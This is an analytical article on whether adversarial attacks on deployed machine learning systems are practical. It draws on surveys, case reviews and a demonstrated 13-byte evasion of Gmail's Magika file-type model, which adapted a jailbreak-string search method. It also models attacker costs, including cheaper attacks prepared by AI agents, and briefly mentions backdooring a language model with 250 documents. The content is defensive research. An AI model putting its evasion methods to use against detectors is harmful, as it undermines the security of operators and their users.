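Attackers also rarely face a model on its own. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The decision depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell why he was caught.

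Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 and the third-place team needed 608. But the third-place team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

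### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full access to the model. Including those, 34.6% described a system open to black-box evasion, which doesn't require seeing inside the model.

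The next table shows how many queries the participants' systems allowed, and how many queries 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Systems allowing this many | Attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

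Most of the attacks need more queries than most systems allow. TextFooler needs an average of 1,134 queries for a long film review, which at most about a quarter of the systems would allow. ROCKET needs 19 for one set of abusive posts, which would also be within the limits of some systems that allow fewer than 100.

Papers on poisoning also tended to assume more access than attackers are likely to have. In 13 of the 16 that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, and only 6.6% said outsiders could access the training data directly. This obstacle doesn't apply to attacks that need very little data, such as the one that used 250 documents to create a backdoor in a language model.

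Participants could report only the kinds of access they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher. The survey also took place in 2023 and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about chatbots and agents, which anyone can reach with an email or a web page.

### Eight alleged attacks

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined eight cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks. Most came from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. The table gives their main reasons for considering the risk limited.

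| Case | Why the risk was limited |
|---|---|
| Text strings that made the antivirus product Cylance accept malware | Researchers found the flaw and the company fixed it |
| Exposed training data and code of a facial recognition service | Outsiders disclosed the leak |
| Emails that got past Proofpoint's spam model | Researchers disclosed the flaw, and other parts of the filter still worked |
| Copying a translation model by querying it | The test covered one pair of languages, and copying them all would be about as much work as building a new system |
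| A printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | The patch draws attention to the wearer |
| A sound that fools voice recognition | It seems to need a known room and a fixed distance from the microphone |
| Deepfakes that passed a Chinese tax office's face check | Stronger identity checks would have prevented much of the fraud |
| Microsoft's alleged copying of Google's search results | It caused Google little visible harm and needed no machine learning |

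Only the tax fraud was a confirmed crime for profit, and it brought in $77 million. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to imitate real people. The case shows that criminals will use AI against a model when the reward is large enough, but not that they need to compute an attack on the model itself.

Eight cases are too few to show how common such attacks are, and Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, which are probably the most common kind. They explain the shortage of white-box attacks by the easier options open to an attacker. Someone who has broken into a company far enough to copy its model can usually get what he wants more easily in another way, such as changing a medical record instead of altering the scan.

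Raff and colleagues consider evasion without white-box access realistic, though they cite a study in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time under real-world conditions, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* likewise found that attacks on commercial image models work less well than research papers claim. Raff and colleagues call poisoning unrealistic, but that looks too optimistic now that Carlini and colleagues have shown how cheaply an attacker can get material into web-scale training data.

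### Detectors that outsiders can't question

An intrusion detector sends its alerts to a company's staff, so an outside attacker doesn't see them. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) conclude that attacks that depend on queries are therefore of little use to outsiders. They consider it more practical for an attacker to change traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results, or to prepare the attack on a surrogate model trained on similar data.

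A surrogate attack also has to work on a detector that keeps changing. elShehaby and Matrawy found that regular retraining on recent traffic can weaken gradient-based attacks, even when the training data contains no adversarial examples. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they describe white-box access to such a detector as highly unrealistic.

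An intruder may still get some feedback, for example if the company cuts his connection soon after he tries something. If the detector is a commercial product, he may be able to buy a copy and practise on it. This is roughly what happened with Cylance, whose product was available to home users. Raff and colleagues thought a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies in that case.

### What the lack of reports can show

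A successful attack may leave no sign. If a filter accepts a fraudulent message, nobody has a reason to examine it unless a victim complains. Even then, the company may discover the fraud but not how the attacker fooled the model, or may prefer not to publish what it knows. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), security engineers mostly lacked the means to detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems.

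The phishing data partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on companies reporting incidents. But it included only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss an attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless. It would probably include an attack that stops as soon as the model changes its answer. Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

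Interviews have uncovered some attacks that never reached the news. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of partly automated fraud against machine learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) used a survey to estimate the number of unreported incidents and concluded that they were less common than other security incidents. The evidence suggests that these hidden attacks are mostly simple.

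### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a computed attack can work on a deployed system. Gmail first scans attachments for known malware. A model called Magika then helps identify each file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the wrong scanner examines it and may miss the malware.

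Google had published Magika, and Gmail's version had the same weights, so an attacker could prepare a file with full knowledge of the deployed model without breaking into anything. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, had Gmail's permission for the test. They adapted Zou and colleagues' method for finding nonsense strings for jailbreaks, and used it to search for bytes they could change without damaging the file.

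Changing up to 13 bytes fooled Magika on about 90% of files in seven common formats. With no limit on the changes, the attack always worked. So few bytes were enough partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file.

Fooling Magika wasn't enough to get malware through Gmail. In the full test, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise and changed it to fool both Magika and older file-type software. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail seemed to send the file to the PDF scanner whenever it had that ending, whatever Magika decided. The altered file reached a second account that the researchers controlled and still opened normally on one version of Linux. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the ending first. This was a single demonstration, so the 90% applies only to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole.

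Google could have left the published model as it was and used a retrained copy in Gmail. An attack that changed ten bytes and was prepared on one copy fooled another only 35% of the time. But an attacker who trained many copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them could regain most of the lost success rate.

The researchers instead had Gmail scramble the bytes with a secret key before its private model reads them. They used one round of AES, a standard encryption method, because more rounds made the model much less accurate. Even an attacker who had trained 512 models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence, which adds less than a microsecond per file. It doesn't stop an attacker who obtains the key, and an attacker who can test files on the deployed model should succeed more than 20% of the time.

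These results concern the bytes of a file, which an attacker can change much more freely than a sentence or a payment network. Many file formats contain space for comments or unused data, where an attacker can write almost anything without affecting what the file does. More generally, a company that deploys a public model unchanged gives every attacker an exact copy to practise on.

### When an attack pays

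Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s and brings in a gain G. It costs C to prepare, and with probability q the attacker gets caught and loses L. The attack is profitable on average if

s × G > C + q × L

A sensible attacker will still choose another method if it leaves him with more money. The table compares a fraudster who wants to get one payment of $20,000 past a bank's model with a spammer who sends a million messages and earns an average of one cent for each that arrives. The figures are invented, except for the seven cents per text and the 52% success rate in the last row, which are Sultana and colleagues' results for rewritten spam.

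| Method | Chance of success | Expected gain | Preparation | Expected loss from being caught | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, simple trick | 40% | $8,000 | $500 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Fraud, computed attack | 60% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Spam, simple misspellings | 10% | $1,000 | $100 | $50 | $850 |
| Spam, one computed text sent to everyone | 50% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $50 | $2,950 |
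| Spam, each message rewritten separately | 52% | $5,200 | $70,000 | $50 | −$64,850 |

For the fraudster, the computed attack works more often than the simple trick and would make a profit, but the simple trick would make more. A computed text is the spammer's best choice because he can spread the cost of preparing it over a million messages. Rewriting every message would ruin him, even at seven cents each.

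The spammer's advantage depends on how long the text keeps working. Each message sent with the computed text earns 0.4 cents more on average than a misspelled one, but the text costs $1,900 more to prepare, so he has to send 475,000 messages to recover the difference. If the filter learns to recognise the text after 100,000, he would have done better with misspellings. An operator can therefore make an attack unprofitable by retraining the filter often or blocking repeated messages, even if the attack is still possible.

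The expected loss can matter more than the preparation cost. If the fraudster's chance of being caught rose from 10% to 30%, his expected loss would reach $9,000, and neither method would be profitable. Checking identities or delaying large payments could have this effect without changing the model.

### If software does the preparation

Much of the cost of a computed attack is skilled work. Mujkanovic and colleagues, for example, spent three days on one graph defence, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour for eight-hour days. If an AI agent could do the same work for $50, attacks that are now too expensive for a single fraud could become worthwhile.

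In the table, the fraudster's computed attack becomes more profitable than the simple trick once its preparation costs less than $4,500. If preparation cost $50, the attack would earn him $8,950, nearly twice what the simple trick earns. Automation could also make the simple trick cheaper, but by at most $500.

OpenAI and Anthropic already automate the search for attacks on their own language models to find weaknesses, as *GPT-Red* and Anthropic's 2026 tests show. This does not show that criminals have done the same. An outsider would have less information and would have to pay for the computing.

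Automation lowers C, but an agent that writes attacks quickly still can't send more queries than the operator allows, and hundreds of automated attempts may raise the chance of being caught. Automation helps most when the attacker can practise on a copy of the model, as with Magika, or try the same text on many victims. Raff and colleagues expected computed attacks to become the easiest option eventually if companies improved only their ordinary security. Automation could make that happen sooner.

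### Training on attacks that nobody could carry out

An unrealistic attack might still be useful to a defender. In adversarial training, a developer adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to resist similar changes. Unrealistic examples are easier to produce than realistic ones, so using them would save effort if they protected the model just as well.

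*On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether training a model on unrealistic adversarial examples protects it against realistic attacks. It compares this with training on realistic examples for text classification, malware detection and the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. On some tasks the unrealistic examples protected the model as well as realistic ones, but on others they helped only a little. Unrealistic examples are easier to produce, but a developer can't assume that training on them will be enough, and needs at least some realistic attacks to test the model.

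Such training can also make the model worse at its ordinary work. When Nasr and colleagues trained Magika to withstand 10 changed bytes, its accuracy on normal files fell from 99% to 97%. Training it to withstand 15 lowered accuracy to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded almost every time.

Raff and colleagues give a formula for when the loss is acceptable. If A is the model's accuracy without the training, z the accuracy it would lose and r the share of inputs that are attacks, the training is worthwhile when

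r × A > z

This ignores the cost of the training. It also assumes that every attack fools the original model, that the sturdier model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs, and that all mistakes do equal damage. With Magika's figures, the training would be worthwhile only if r were more than 0.02/0.99, which means over 2% of all files would have to be attacks. But missed malware usually does more damage than an ordinary mistake. If it did 100 times as much damage, the training would be worthwhile once about one file in 4,850 was an attack.

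A developer may also be able to make a model more robust by simplifying it. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 versions of an intrusion detector and found that networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were generally harder to fool. One such model withstood attacks better than larger, adversarially trained ones, and it still classified nearly all ordinary traffic correctly. But the attacks changed the detector's input numbers directly, so the comparison doesn't show how well the models would resist traffic that an intruder could actually send.
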